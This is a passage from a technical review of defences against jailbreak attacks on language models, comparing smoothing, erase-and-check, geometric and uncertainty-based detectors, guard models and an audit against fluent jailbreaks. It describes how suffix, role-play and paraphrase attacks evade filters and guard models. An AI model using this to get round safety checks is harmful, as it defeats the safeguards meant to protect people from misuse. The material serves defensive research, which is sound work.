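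Rewriting often turned the suffix into an instruction instead of removing it. Ji and colleagues examined 100 paraphrased GCG prompts. The suffix had become a request for a particular format, such as a poem, in 25 of them, for computer code in 23, for a change of tone in 17, for role-play in 10 and for a change of language in 8. In the other 17, the paraphrase dropped the suffix.

The paraphrasing model might have invented these readings, so the researchers showed people an answer to an original GCG prompt and two paraphrased prompts, one of them made from that GCG prompt. People picked the correct paraphrase 74% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. Some of the gibberish therefore seems to have conveyed a style or format to the model. When a rewritten GCG prompt fails, it may be because the model can more easily recognise the harmful request once the whole text is readable.

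### Erasing the end of the prompt

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) describes a defence called *erase-and-check*. It runs a safety filter on the prompt, deletes the last token, runs the filter again, and continues until it has deleted *d* tokens. It rejects the prompt if the filter flags any version, rather than taking a vote.

Suppose an attacker adds "lantern ;; sevenfold cheese" to a request for help with embezzlement. Somewhere in the process, the program will have deleted exactly those tokens, and the filter will see the plain request. This leads to a guarantee for every suffix of up to d tokens:

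share of attacked prompts rejected ≥ share of plain harmful prompts that the filter flags

This guarantee holds however fragile the suffix is and whether or not it is gibberish, unlike SmoothLLM's. The defender only has to test the filter on plain harmful requests. Llama 2 flagged 92% of them when used as the filter, and DistilBERT, a small classifier trained for the purpose, flagged all 120 in its test set. With d = 20, Llama 2 let through 97% of harmless prompts and DistilBERT let through 98%.

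The guarantee covers only text that an attacker adds to a request the filter already recognises as harmful. If the attacker rewrites the whole request as a scene in a novel, deleting words from the end may never leave a request that the filter recognises. The guarantee also doesn't protect a film-review classifier, because "The film was dull" is harmless with or without a suffix.

If the attacker can put tokens anywhere in the prompt, the program has far more versions to check. For a prompt of 100 tokens and d = 20, it needs 21 checks to cover suffixes but about 1,800 to cover a continuous block at any position. If up to six added tokens can be scattered throughout the prompt, it needs more than a billion. In Kumar and colleagues' tests, covering six scattered tokens took DistilBERT an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Each extra check is also another chance to flag a harmless prompt.

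Checking a random 30% of the shortened versions was much faster and still caught more than 90% of GCG prompts, but this sampling method has no guarantee.

### Hiding words and filling them in

*Self-denoised smoothing* hides random words in each copy, asks the model to fill the gaps with fluent text that keeps the meaning, and takes a vote on the results. *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising* (2023) describes the method, and *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) describes a later version. If more than 60% of the words are hidden, the later version deletes the gaps instead of filling them, because guesses could change the meaning too much.

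In classification tasks, the method can guarantee that the majority label stays the same when an attacker replaces a limited number of words. Suppose the film's publicist replaces five words in a 100-word review, and each copy hides 90 words at random. About 58% of the copies will hide all five replacements, making them identical to copies of the original review with the same words hidden. The attack can therefore change the label on at most 42% of copies. If the classifier labelled 95% of the original's copies negative, it will still label at least 53% of the new ones negative.

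However, the classifier now has to judge a review from ten words. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) describes the same trade-off in a newer method that shows the model random subsets of a prompt's tokens. Smaller subsets are more likely to exclude the attacker's tokens, but they make the text harder for the model to classify correctly.

In tests with the model Alpaca under one automated attack, self-denoised smoothing raised accuracy from 52% to 64.5% on film reviews and from 58.5% to 70% on news stories. Accuracy on unaltered text hardly changed.

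The jailbreak tests hid at most 30% of the words. At that rate, even a single changed word stays visible in 70% of copies, so the argument above does not guarantee protection. *Breaking the Assumptions*, a 2026 audit of such defences, notes that neither self-denoised nor semantic smoothing has a guarantee against jailbreaks. The table shows the percentage of attacks that Vicuna-13B refused. All the attacks had succeeded without a defence.

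| Attack | Share of text altered | SmoothLLM | Hiding words only | Hiding and refilling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 5% | 86 | 88 | 92 |
| GCG | 15% | 74 | 88 | 100 |
| GCG | 30% | 24 | 86 | 100 |
| PAIR | 5% | 62 | 52 | 52 |
| PAIR | 15% | 72 | 60 | 72 |
| PAIR | 30% | 54 | 78 | 86 |

SmoothLLM's drop to 24% is less alarming than it looks because the researchers counted only explicit refusals as successes for the defence. When the edits were heavy, the model often said that it did not understand the prompt, and these replies did not count. Refilling the gaps avoids such replies, so part of its advantage over SmoothLLM comes from the scoring. Against PAIR, refilling had no advantage over SmoothLLM until the researchers altered 30% of the text.

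### Editing and rewriting compared

Most of these experiments used Vicuna, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, which newer models surpassed long ago, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. Scores also vary between studies. PAIR succeeded on 86% of requests to an undefended Llama-2-7B in the semantic-smoothing paper, but on only 12% in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026). Comparisons within one study are more useful. Lin and colleagues tested several defences, and the table shows their results for Qwen2.5-7B, the newest of their four models. AutoDAN-Turbo is a newer attack that combines different jailbreak strategies.

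| Defence | GCG success (%) | PAIR success (%) | AutoDAN-Turbo success (%) | Instructions followed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.4 | 32 | 60 | 61.6 |
| SmoothLLM | 12.0 | 24 | 53 | 31.3 |
| Semantic smoothing with policy | 2.4 | 14 | 46 | 56.2 |
| Erase-and-check | 10.3 | 6 | 34 | 34.4 |
| Editing, then rewriting, with policy | 1.0 | 10 | 38 | 58.0 |

SmoothLLM halved the share of instructions that the model followed and did little against the fluent attacks. Erase-and-check did best against those attacks, even though its guarantee does not apply to them. However, it did nearly as much damage to harmless prompts as SmoothLLM did. Its filter checks many versions of every prompt and rejects the prompt if it flags any of them.

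The last row is Lin and colleagues' own method, which edits random characters or words in each copy and then has the model rewrite the damaged text. In one example, a user asked for a letter written in lower case. The model used normal capitalization when the prompt was only edited, but followed the instruction when the edited prompt was also rewritten.

Their system also uses the copies only to decide whether to answer. If most copies get a refusal, it returns one of the refusals, and otherwise it answers the original prompt. This reduces the damage to answers to harmless prompts. Robey and colleagues had tried a similar rule and found that it removed the loss on their instruction-following test. However, their paper says the system answers the original prompt when the altered copies produce safe answers, which is probably a mistake, because it would give a successful attacker the harmful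 answer.

Lin and colleagues' guarantee is a general statement about voting. To make the vote safe with a probability of at least 1 − ε, it is enough that

α ≥ ½ + √(ln(1 ∕ ε) ∕ 2N)

With ten copies and ε = 0.05, the bound requires each copy to have a 0.89 probability of breaking the attack. The exact binomial formula requires only about 0.70, so the bound is looser than the paper suggests. More importantly, the bound does not show that any particular attack meets this condition. AutoDAN-Turbo still succeeded on 38% of requests to Qwen2.5-7B.

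Paraphrasing damages a prompt less than character edits do, but a faithful paraphrase also preserves a harmful request and its framing. A summary that leaves out a fictional scene might lead the model to refuse the request, but it might also lead the model to refuse a novelist's prompt.

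## Can the meaning of a prompt be judged in a single pass?

Answer-consistency checks and rewrite-and-vote defences need several answers to every prompt. Other detectors make one pass over the prompt, or over the prompt and the start of one answer, and calculate a score that should differ between attacks and harmless text. Most measure an indirect sign of an attack, such as the arrangement of the prompt's embeddings or the model's uncertainty about its answer. Guard models instead learn from labelled examples to judge whether the content is unsafe.

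### The geometry of a prompt

A prompt's word embeddings form a path through a space with hundreds of dimensions. Yung, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CurvaLID*, propose that attacks follow more erratic paths than ordinary prompts and end up in emptier parts of the space. They measure the bend between two neighbouring words as

curvature = θ ∕ (1 ∕ |u| + 1 ∕ |v|)

where u and v are the words' vectors, |u| and |v| are their lengths, and θ is the angle between them in radians. If both vectors have length 2 and the angle is 60° (1.05 radians), the curvature is 1.05. If both have length 4, it is 2.09. Longer vectors count for more because common words that carry little meaning tend to have short ones. The program averages the curvature over the whole prompt.

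The second measure, local intrinsic dimensionality, estimates in how many directions a prompt's nearest neighbours spread out around it:

dimension ≈ μ ∕ (w − μ)

where w is the distance to the furthest of the k nearest neighbours and μ is the average distance to all k. If the neighbours lie evenly along a line, μ is about half of w and the result is 1. If they cover a flat surface, μ is about two-thirds of w and the result is 2. (The paper's main definition also multiplies by k, but its algorithm does not.) The average score was 19.5 for attacks and 3.5 for harmless prompts.

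CurvaLID takes these measurements from the activations of a small neural network, which it first trains to tell which of four collections of harmless prompts a text came from. In the network's two main layers, attacks had 41% and 37% more curvature than harmless prompts, compared with only about 10% more in the original word embeddings. Most of the contrast therefore comes from a network trained only to sort harmless prompts. A high score may mainly show that a prompt is unlike those in the four collections, so CurvaLID is closer to a typicality check than to a test of whether the text makes sense.

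A second small network, trained on labelled prompts, uses the measurements to classify each prompt as harmless or an attack. Yung and colleagues drew 1,200 harmless prompts from the four collections and 1,319 attacks from four others, including GCG prompts and handwritten jailbreaks. In the test, the detector caught every attack and flagged 1.6% of the harmless prompts. The accuracies for individual collections suggest that the test used only about 60 prompts from each, so the detector probably flagged about four harmless prompts.

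In separate tests, CurvaLID also caught every PAIR and AutoDAN prompt and every prompt in a collection of persuasive attacks. It flagged 2.7% of harmless prompts in the PAIR and AutoDAN tests and 4.8% in the persuasive-attack test. Text-probability checks do much worse on fluent attacks. But a detector trained on labelled attacks may be recognising the style of a particular collection. When Yung and colleagues replaced the second network with Isolation Forest, which needed no attacks for training, the detector caught 90% of attacks and flagged 9% of harmless prompts. Those figures are probably a better guide to how it would handle an unfamiliar attack.

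CurvaLID also classified 99.4% of prompts correctly in a test with harmful requests in nine languages other than English, but the harmless prompts came from the original English collections. A program that flagged everything not in English would have done just as well, and the test does not show whether CurvaLID would wrongly flag a harmless question in Thai.

### Separating a prompt into parts

Fang and Fang (2026), in *Disentangling Adversarial Prompts*, also examine relationships between words, but they try to isolate the malicious part of a prompt. Their program treats the tokens as points in a network and links each pair with a strength equal to the cosine similarity of their embeddings. It then calculates a matrix called the Laplacian:

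L = D − A

where A contains the strengths of the links and D contains each token's total strength on its diagonal. The second-smallest eigenvalue of L, written λ₂, is low when the tokens form two groups with only weak links between them.

The film publicist's attack includes the words "film", "dull", "lantern" and "cheese". If "film" and "dull" have a similarity of 0.9, as do "lantern" and "cheese", and every other pair has a similarity of 0.1, λ₂ is 0.4. If every pair has a similarity of 0.9, λ₂ is 3.6. But a low λ₂ cannot identify an attack by itself, because harmless prompts also combine unrelated material, such as a recipe and an instruction to translate it.

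The system gets more features from a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses the prompt's embeddings and then reconstructs them. Fang and Fang want this network to put malicious and harmless content into statistically independent parts of the compressed version. However, its training objective only rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises compressed versions that stray from a standard distribution. The objective contains no information about which part is malicious, so the final classifier, a small model trained on labelled prompts, has to learn that.

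If the classifier flags a prompt, the system removes or rephrases the suspicious parts and passes on the rest. This works well for the hijacked spam filter, where the attacker's instruction follows an otherwise complete email. It works less well for a film scene about embezzlement, where the harmful request may run through the whole text.

The system's average detection accuracy was 92.3%, with a false positive rate of 3.7% and a delay of 12.3 milliseconds per prompt. Accuracy fell to 82.7% without the autoencoder and to 85.3% without the network of words. Accuracy was 89.7% on 1,000 attacks that used paraphrasing and obfuscation techniques absent from the training data.

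These figures are hard to interpret because Fang and Fang do not say whether "detection accuracy" covers all prompts or only attacks. If it covers all prompts, the system caught between 86% and 89% of the attacks in the three main collections. They also cite a survey of jailbreaking techniques as the source of a collection they call JailBreakBench, and a paper about a defence as the source of another collection. Readers therefore cannot tell which prompts the system was tested on, so the results deserve less weight than those from identifiable public collections.

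### Using the answer to interpret the prompt

An answer can resolve an ambiguity in the question. In *PROOD*, Tint (2025) gives the example of someone asking how to kill a child. In computing, a "child" is a process started by another process, so an answer about operating systems would show that the question was harmless.

PROOD needs no human-labelled examples. The operator names a category, such as "harmful or illegal", and the model LLaMA 3 writes 200 prompts that fit it and 200 that do not. LLaMA 3 also answers them all. The program joins the embeddings of each prompt and its answer into one long vector, Z, and fits a Gaussian distribution, the many-dimensional form of the bell curve, to each group. A new prompt and answer get the score

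Λ(Z) = ln[p₊(Z) ∕ p₋(Z)]

where p₊ is the probability density under the distribution for the category and p₋ is the density under the other distribution.

Suppose Z were a single number, with an average of 2 for harmful examples and 0 for the others, and a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. A Z of 1.5 would give a Λ of 1, or a 73% probability that the example is harmful if both groups are equally common. PROOD flags a prompt only above 99%, so Z would have to exceed about 3.3. It recalculates the score after each token of the answer, so it can often stop early. If the probability is still between 1% and 99% after 20 tokens, it lets the prompt through.

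The embeddings have far more dimensions than the program can model fully with 400 examples. Tint therefore assumes that each number in the prompt's embedding is correlated only with the matching number in the answer's. Without this simplification, the detector's F1 was zero.

One test included both ordinary instructions and harmful AdvBench requests with junk text added. PROOD had an F1 of 0.934, compared with 0.784 for GPT-4 used as a classifier. At a threshold that caught 95% of the attacks, PROOD flagged 2.1% of the harmless prompts. A second test, OR-Bench, is harder because it contains harmless prompts about sensitive subjects, such as a request to correct stereotypes about Polish people. PROOD's average F1 there was 0.927, slightly above GPT-4's 0.911.

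In the comparison with PROOD's closest rival, a detector called COOD, at least one of two reported figures is wrong. The paper reports that COOD flagged 7.8% of harmless prompts at the threshold that caught 95% of the AdvBench attacks. Its AUROC must then be at least 0.95 × (1 − 0.078), or 0.876, but the paper gives 0.821.

It is also unclear how PROOD would handle a successful jailbreak. LLaMA 3 probably refused many of the harmful prompts it had written, so PROOD may have learned partly to recognise refusals. Tint does not report how many of the test attacks got a harmful answer. If most of them failed, PROOD could have relied on refusals, which a successful attack would not produce.

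### Uncertainty in the first ten tokens

Rubenbauer, Steindl and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy*, examine only the first ten tokens of the answer, not the prompt. They expect a safety-trained model to be confident when it helps with a harmless request or refuses a harmful one. A successful attack should put the model in a less familiar situation, where its next-token probabilities are more spread out.

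Their detector, SENTRY, uses a score called TokenSAR, which other researchers designed for detecting false answers. It is a weighted average of each token's surprise:

TokenSAR = r₁s₁ + r₂s₂ + … + r₁₀s₁₀

where sᵢ is the surprise of token i and the weights rᵢ add up to 1. To find the weights, the program removes each token in turn and measures how much the embedding of the sentence changes. Suppose an answer has three tokens with surprises of 0.1, 0.3 and 2.0, and removing them changes the embedding by 0.02, 0.08 and 0.30. The weights are then 0.05, 0.20 and 0.75, and the score is 1.57. A plain average would be 0.80, because it would give the two unimportant tokens as much weight as the important one.

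SENTRY lets an answer through if it contains a stock refusal phrase. Otherwise, it flags the answer if its score is above the 75th percentile for harmless prompts. The main test used 50 harmless prompts, 50 plain harmful requests and 50 attacks. A phrase search was used to identify which attacks had succeeded. The table gives F1 scores for five of the models.

| Model | SENTRY | Plain average of surprise | Llama Guard 3 1B |
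|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.04 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.88 |

Weighting the tokens helped on most models but made no difference on Llama 2. The comparison with the guard model Llama Guard is less informative because it was given the same ten tokens, and an answer that turns harmful later may contain nothing objectionable in them. On Vicuna, attacks had slightly lower TokenSAR scores than harmless prompts, which Rubenbauer and colleagues attribute to the model's weak safety training.

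SENTRY's threshold is set to flag about a quarter of harmless prompts, but the true rate could be higher. For Llama 3 8B, the 50 harmless prompts gave a threshold of 0.21. In a set of about 2,000 prompts, the middle half of the harmless ones had an average score of 0.24, so the detector would probably have flagged about half of the harmless prompts or more. On XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, it apparently let only 70% through.

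All 50 attacks on each model also used the same wrapping around different requests, and on most models that wrapping included an instruction to reply in a cipher. Such an instruction could make the first tokens harder to predict even if the request were harmless. The experiment therefore does not show whether TokenSAR would rise when a user falsely claims permission and the model begins an ordinary, helpful answer.

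### What guard models learn

A guard model can learn that instructions for embezzlement are unsafe even when the wording is conventional. TokenSAR is not designed to recognize unsafe content and cannot do so. On Llama 3 8B, TokenSAR scores averaged 0.12 for plain harmful requests and 0.15 for harmless ones, because the model refused the harmful requests as confidently as it answered the harmless ones.

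Like guard models, CurvaLID and Fang and Fang's system use labelled examples, in their case to train their final classifiers. But CurvaLID's final classifier receives only three numbers, two for curvature and one for dimensionality, which is too little to represent what a request is about. With so little input, it trains in about 15 minutes on one graphics processor and works independently of the model it protects. A guard model processes the whole text, so it can use much more of the meaning, but it needs a separate and usually larger computation. CPD Online, the detector that tracks a model's uncertainty, can therefore save computation by selecting which prompts a guard checks.

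A guard model's training also limits its judgement. Rubenbauer and colleagues note that Llama Guard was trained on a fixed list of hazards and mostly English text, and has to be updated to cover new kinds of harm. It may also be vulnerable to prompt injection, because it is a language model that reads an attacker's text.

These limits matter because guard models are among the safeguards against serious misuse. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that the risk of someone using AI for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on developers' safeguards and how they test them.

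### How paraphrasing changes a guard's verdict

In an example from *Guarding the Meaning*, a guard model scored one polite refusal 0.98 for safety and another refusal 0.41, which counts as unsafe.

The researchers tested six open guard models on answers to prompts from ToxiGen, a hate speech dataset. They had a small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, paraphrase each answer several times and discard any paraphrase it judged to have a different meaning. The table shows how often at least one remaining paraphrase reversed the guard model's label. It groups the answers by their original safety score: up to 0.25 (unsafe), between 0.25 and 0.75 (uncertain), and 0.75 or more (safe). The last two columns show the average across the three groups before and after the researchers' consistency training.

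| Guard model | Unsafe (%) | Uncertain (%) | Safe (%) | Average before (%) | Average after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard 3 8B | 50.0 | 83.3 | 0.3 | 44.5 | 24.7 |
| LLaMA Guard 3 1B | 75.0 | 76.9 | 0.8 | 50.9 | 18.2 |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 60.0 | 23.6 | 0.1 | 27.9 | 9.1 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 35.7 | 48.6 | 0.8 | 28.4 | 15.2 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 38.9 | 50.0 | 0.6 | 29.8 | 15.7 |
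| ShieldGemma 2B | 53.1 | 51.4 | 0.5 | 35.0 | 6.5 |

Reversals among the uncertain answers are unsurprising, since a small change in score can move them across 0.5. The first column is more worrying, because paraphrasing changed the guard's label to safe in more than a third of the cases where it had rated an answer unsafe with high confidence. Safe answers almost never changed label. Rates of exactly 50%, 75% and 60% suggest, though, that some of the groups may have been small.

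Some reversals may also reflect real changes in meaning. When the researchers compared Qwen's judgements with human ratings on a standard test, only 64% of the pairs it accepted had been rated very similar by people. Keeping only its most confident judgements raised this share to 92%, but left just 6.5% of the pairs that people had rated very similar. In one of the paper's examples, an instruction to let nobody in became one to prevent unauthorised access, and the safety score rose from 0.21 to 0.90. The second instruction would allow some people in, which is a reason for a guard to score it differently.

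### Training a guard to be consistent

Consistency training teaches chat models to treat a disguised request like a direct one. *Guarding the Meaning* applies a similar idea to a guard model's scores, without human labels. For each set of paraphrases, the method chooses a target score and trains the guard to score every paraphrase closer to it.

Using the average score as the target often pushed scores upwards. The guards then reversed fewer labels partly because they called more answers safe, and their accuracy fell. The researchers instead chose a more cautious target based on how the scores are distributed. If most paraphrases score low and a few score much higher, the target is the 25th percentile, so training pulls the few high scores down. If most score high and a few score much lower, the target is the 75th percentile. For roughly symmetrical scores, it is the 40th.

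Suppose five paraphrases of an unsafe answer have scores of 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.60 and 0.90. The average is 0.37, but the 25th percentile is 0.12. Training towards 0.12 lowers the two scores that had crossed into the safe range and hardly changes the others.

This reduced the average reversal rate for all six guards. Accuracy on BeaverTails, a collection of answers with human safety labels, rose by between 1.2 and 3.3 percentage points for five guards and fell by 0.1 for the sixth. After training, both ShieldGemma models were more consistent but still right only about 49% of the time, no better than chance.

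The researchers also rewrote answers in styles that the training had not included, such as legal language and pirate talk. Before training, the rewrites reversed at least one label for 20% to 85% of the clearly unsafe answers, depending on the guard. After training, they did so for 17% to 37%. But reversals among clearly safe answers became more common for three of the six guards. Granite Guardian 8B's rate rose from 19% to 27%, so it would have blocked more harmless answers because of their style.

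The paper reports that temperature scaling, a much simpler adjustment, also improves consistency. It makes all of a guard's scores more or less extreme without retraining the guard. For ShieldGemma, reversals among uncertain answers fell from 50% to 3%. But temperature scaling leaves every score on the same side of 0.5, so it cannot change any label. It only moves answers between confidence groups, and the guard would still mislabel any paraphrase it mislabeled before.

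## Do the checks hold against fluent or adaptive attacks?

Researchers designed many of these defences to stop gibberish suffixes and tested them on only a few fluent attacks. In August 2026, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy published *Breaking the Assumptions*, an audit that used only fluent jailbreaks. It tests the defences outside the conditions they were built for, but its prompts were not written to beat a particular defence. An adaptive attack is harder to stop because the attacker designs it with knowledge of the defence.

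### An audit with fluent jailbreaks

Pratap and colleagues took 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources, including Reddit, GitHub and academic papers, and from a set they had written. Many of the prompts use role-play, invented personas or hypothetical scenarios. The researchers tested them on six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters, run on their own computer without any company's filters. They used the guard model Llama Guard 3 to label whether each answer gave the attacker meaningful help, and three people checked some of the labels.

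For each defence, the researchers identified an assumption it relies on. Before looking at the results, they wrote down what should happen if fluent attacks violate that assumption.

| Defence | Assumption | Prediction for fluent attacks |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothLLM | Changing a few characters breaks the attack | No drop in attack success, whatever the number of copies |
| Erase-and-check | Deleting the end exposes a plain harmful request | The same success rate however much is deleted |
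| Self-denoised smoothing | Hiding and refilling words removes the attack | The model rebuilds the attack, so the outcome depends on the model |
| Semantic smoothing | Rewording breaks the attack | No drop in attack success, and copies of a prompt all succeed or all fail |
| Perplexity filter | Attacks are improbable text | Almost no detections at any threshold |

The next table gives attack success rates in per cent.

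| Model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-check | Self-denoised smoothing | Semantic smoothing | Perplexity filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0 | 4 | 11 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Phi-4 14B | 24 | 38 | 20 | 36 | 32 | 11 |
| Granite 4.1 30B | 56 | 49 | 43 | 28 | 62.5 | 52 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
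| Mean | 13.33 | 15.17 | 13.16 | 10.66 | 16.00 | 11.53 |

No defence lowered the mean by more than 2.67 points, and two raised it. The perplexity filter flagged none of the 3,000 records, which covered 100 prompts, six models and five thresholds.

### Why a rewrite can preserve the attack

The researchers argue that rewriting a prompt without changing its meaning doesn't remove an attack that depends on that meaning, such as a request about embezzlement framed as a scene for a novel. Misspelling words or deleting text from the end of the prompt also leaves such a framing largely intact. Hiding 30% of the words may not help either, because a model can often guess them from the rest.

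The results for individual prompts support this diagnosis better than the means do. With semantic smoothing, the rewrites of a prompt tended to all succeed or all fail, although the paper doesn't give the counts. With erase-and-check, the success rate was 13.16% whether the program deleted up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt. In all 1,800 records, the shortened versions of a prompt were all safe or all unsafe.

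The erase-and-check results are hard to interpret. In 283 records, every shortened version of the prompt was unsafe, yet the researchers count 91 of these as successful attacks that the defence missed. If "unsafe" means that the safety filter flagged the text, erase-and-check should have rejected all 283 prompts, since it rejects a prompt when any version is flagged. The attack success rate would then have been about 8% instead of 13%.

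Some of the predictions were also easier to satisfy than others. Almost any result for self-denoised smoothing would fit the prediction that the outcome depends on the model, including Granite's fall and Phi-4's rise. The prediction for SmoothLLM covers any number of copies, but the researchers tested only ten. The perplexity prediction was more specific, and the result agrees with that of Alon and Kamfonas, whose check failed to catch handwritten jailbreaks.

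### Two models determine the averages

Four of the six models refused all 100 prompts without any defence, so every successful attack in the baseline was against Phi-4 or Granite. On the other four models, a defence could only leave the success rate at zero or appear to raise it.

This affects one of the audit's main findings, that the success rate rose above the model's baseline in 11 of the 30 combinations of model and defence. Seven of the 11 involve models that started at zero, and two of those seven used the perplexity filter that never flagged anything. On Phi-4 and Granite, the rate rose in four combinations and fell in six. The audit's own statistical test, applied to the means, gives no significant difference from the baseline for any of the five defences. The audit therefore provides little evidence that the defences lowered the success rate on average, and it doesn't show that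 they raised it.

So many models may have refused these prompts because developers can find popular jailbreaks online and train their models to refuse them. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, three well-known persona prompts succeeded on at most 1% of requests to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, even with five attempts per request. The same requests without a persona succeeded 7% and 5% of the time, respectively. The researchers suggest that newer safety training targets these fixed personas. New fluent attacks might therefore have succeeded more often on the four resistant models and given the defences something to prevent.

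### Differences that no defence can explain

The perplexity filter flagged nothing, so every prompt reached the model unchanged, and the results should match those with no defence, apart from chance. But the attack success rate on Phi-4 was 24% with no defence and 11% with the filter. That 13-point difference is almost as large as the 14-point rise that Pratap and colleagues attribute to SmoothLLM.

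They report a p-value of about 0.03 for the SmoothLLM rise, meaning chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 3% of the time. The same test gives a p-value of about 0.02 for 24 and 11 successes out of 100. That result would count as evidence that the filter protected Phi-4, even though the filter detected nothing.

An unclear step in the experiment could explain some of this. The researchers write that a "token-ratio heuristic" filtered another 803 records, even though no score had crossed the threshold. They do not say what this heuristic did. If it blocked prompts, it might have lowered Phi-4's success rate, but it could not have raised the rate on Gemma from 0% to 5% or on DeepSeek from 0% to 1.2%.

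DeepSeek's 1.2% is six successes in 500 records across five thresholds. The filter flagged nothing at any threshold, so if DeepSeek had answered each prompt once and the judge had labelled each answer once, the same successes would have appeared at all five and the total would be a multiple of five. Because six is not, some answers or labels must have changed between thresholds.

With erase-and-check, the attack success rate on DeepSeek rose from 0% to 11%. This result is even stranger because erase-and-check, in its usual form, either rejects a prompt or passes it on unchanged, so it cannot make a model more compliant.

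Random variation in the models' answers probably explains part of these differences. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 plain harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model received every request 20 times, with different random seeds and temperatures (temperature controls how random the choice of tokens is). A judge labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests got more than one label. For Llama 3.1 8B at a temperature of 0.7, the label of a single answer matched the majority label of five answers 92.8% of the time.

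The requests that the models were more likely to answer also had the least stable labels. If the same is true of jailbreaks, results for Phi-4 and Granite would vary more between runs than those for the four resistant models, with or without a defence. The judge also adds variation. In Larsen's study, it gave conflicting labels to 3.6% of pairs of identical answers from Qwen 2.5 and 0.4% of those from Llama.

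But changes in opposite directions partly cancel out over 100 prompts. If every prompt had an independent 24% chance of success, the difference between two runs would have a standard deviation of about 6 points, or less if some prompts nearly always worked and others nearly always failed. A 13-point difference would therefore be unusual. If attacks on DeepSeek really succeeded 11% of the time, it would be far more unusual for the model to refuse all 100 prompts, as it did without a defence. Random variation in the answers is therefore probably not the only difference between the runs. A setting may have changed, or the way the judge received the answers. Until someone identifies the cause, the SmoothLLM result on Phi-4 is weak evidence that altering characters makes a model less safe.

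The researchers also made no correction for testing many combinations. With 30 comparisons, a common correction would require a p-value below about 0.002, which the SmoothLLM result would not meet. They treated the two sets of answers as independent, although both came from the same 100 prompts. Comparing the answers prompt by prompt could weaken the evidence for the rise or strengthen it considerably. Repeating the undefended runs would be even more useful, because it would show how much the rates vary without a defence.

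The fall in Granite's attack success rate from 56% to 28% with self-denoised smoothing is more likely to be a real effect than the SmoothLLM rise. It is twice as large, and its p-value is below 0.001, small enough to remain significant after the correction. For this defence, 43 of the 600 runs failed with errors, but these could explain the fall only if about half were on Granite and nearly all of those would have been successful attacks. The strongest effect in this part of the audit is therefore an improvement, even though the diagnosis predicts that the defence will rebuild this type of attack.

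### Fluent attacks that rewriting weakened

Lin and colleagues provide further evidence that rewriting can sometimes stop a fluent attack. They tested defences against PAIR in two ways. In the fixed test, they prepared the prompts against an undefended model and then sent them to the defended one. In the adaptive test, PAIR attacked the defended model directly and could revise each prompt after seeing how the whole system responded. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

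| Defence | Vicuna, fixed | Vicuna, adaptive | GPT-3.5, fixed | GPT-3.5, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | – | 56 | – |
| Perplexity filter | 96 | 98 | 42 | 46 |
| SmoothLLM | 52 | 60 | 34 | 40 |
| Semantic smoothing, random choice | 42 | 48 | 28 | 34 |
| Semantic smoothing, learned policy | 22 | 28 | 24 | 22 |
| Erase-and-check | 6 | 12 | 8 | 10 |

Semantic smoothing with a learned policy reduced PAIR's success rate on Vicuna from 98% to 22%, but it had no clear benefit in the audit. The prompts may explain the difference. PAIR tunes each prompt to one request and one model, so a prompt may work only in its exact form. A jailbreak that people have shared online for years has probably worked with many requests and on several models. Summaries can also remove part of the framing. The diagnosis is therefore most convincing for faithful rewrites of attacks that work in many wordings.

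The models in this comparison are old, and Lin and colleagues were promoting a rival defence. Like the audit, they found that the perplexity filter had almost no effect on attacks against Vicuna. On GPT-3.5, the attack success rate fell from 56% to 42%, but the paper doesn't show how much of that drop came from prompts the filter flagged.

*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* compares a perplexity filter with guard models on the same five attacks, which include fluent prompts and attacks optimised on other models. On Vicuna and GPT-3.5, the perplexity filter reduced attack success by an average of 19.2% relative to no defence, while WildGuard, a guard model that screens prompts, reduced it by 79.9%. Combining WildGuard with a smaller guard, PromptGuard, gave a reduction of 86.7%, and adding the perplexity filter raised this to 90.2%. A perplexity filter can therefore add some protection, but in this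 test most of the protection came from models trained to recognise harmful requests or known attacks. The researchers chose the five attacks for their success against undefended models, so these figures don't show how well the guards would stop an attacker trying to evade them. They left out the strongest commercial models because attacks almost never succeeded on them in pilot runs.

Neither the audit nor these comparisons tested JailGuard or NegBLEURT Forest. JailGuard might still work where a vote fails, because JailGuard needs only some disagreement among the answers. But the audit suggests that the rewrites of a prompt usually all succeed or all fail, and when they all succeed, JailGuard would have no disagreement to detect. NegBLEURT Forest doesn't rely on rewording, so its results on fluent attacks would depend on whether it could recognise that the model had complied.

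### Attacks that take the defence into account

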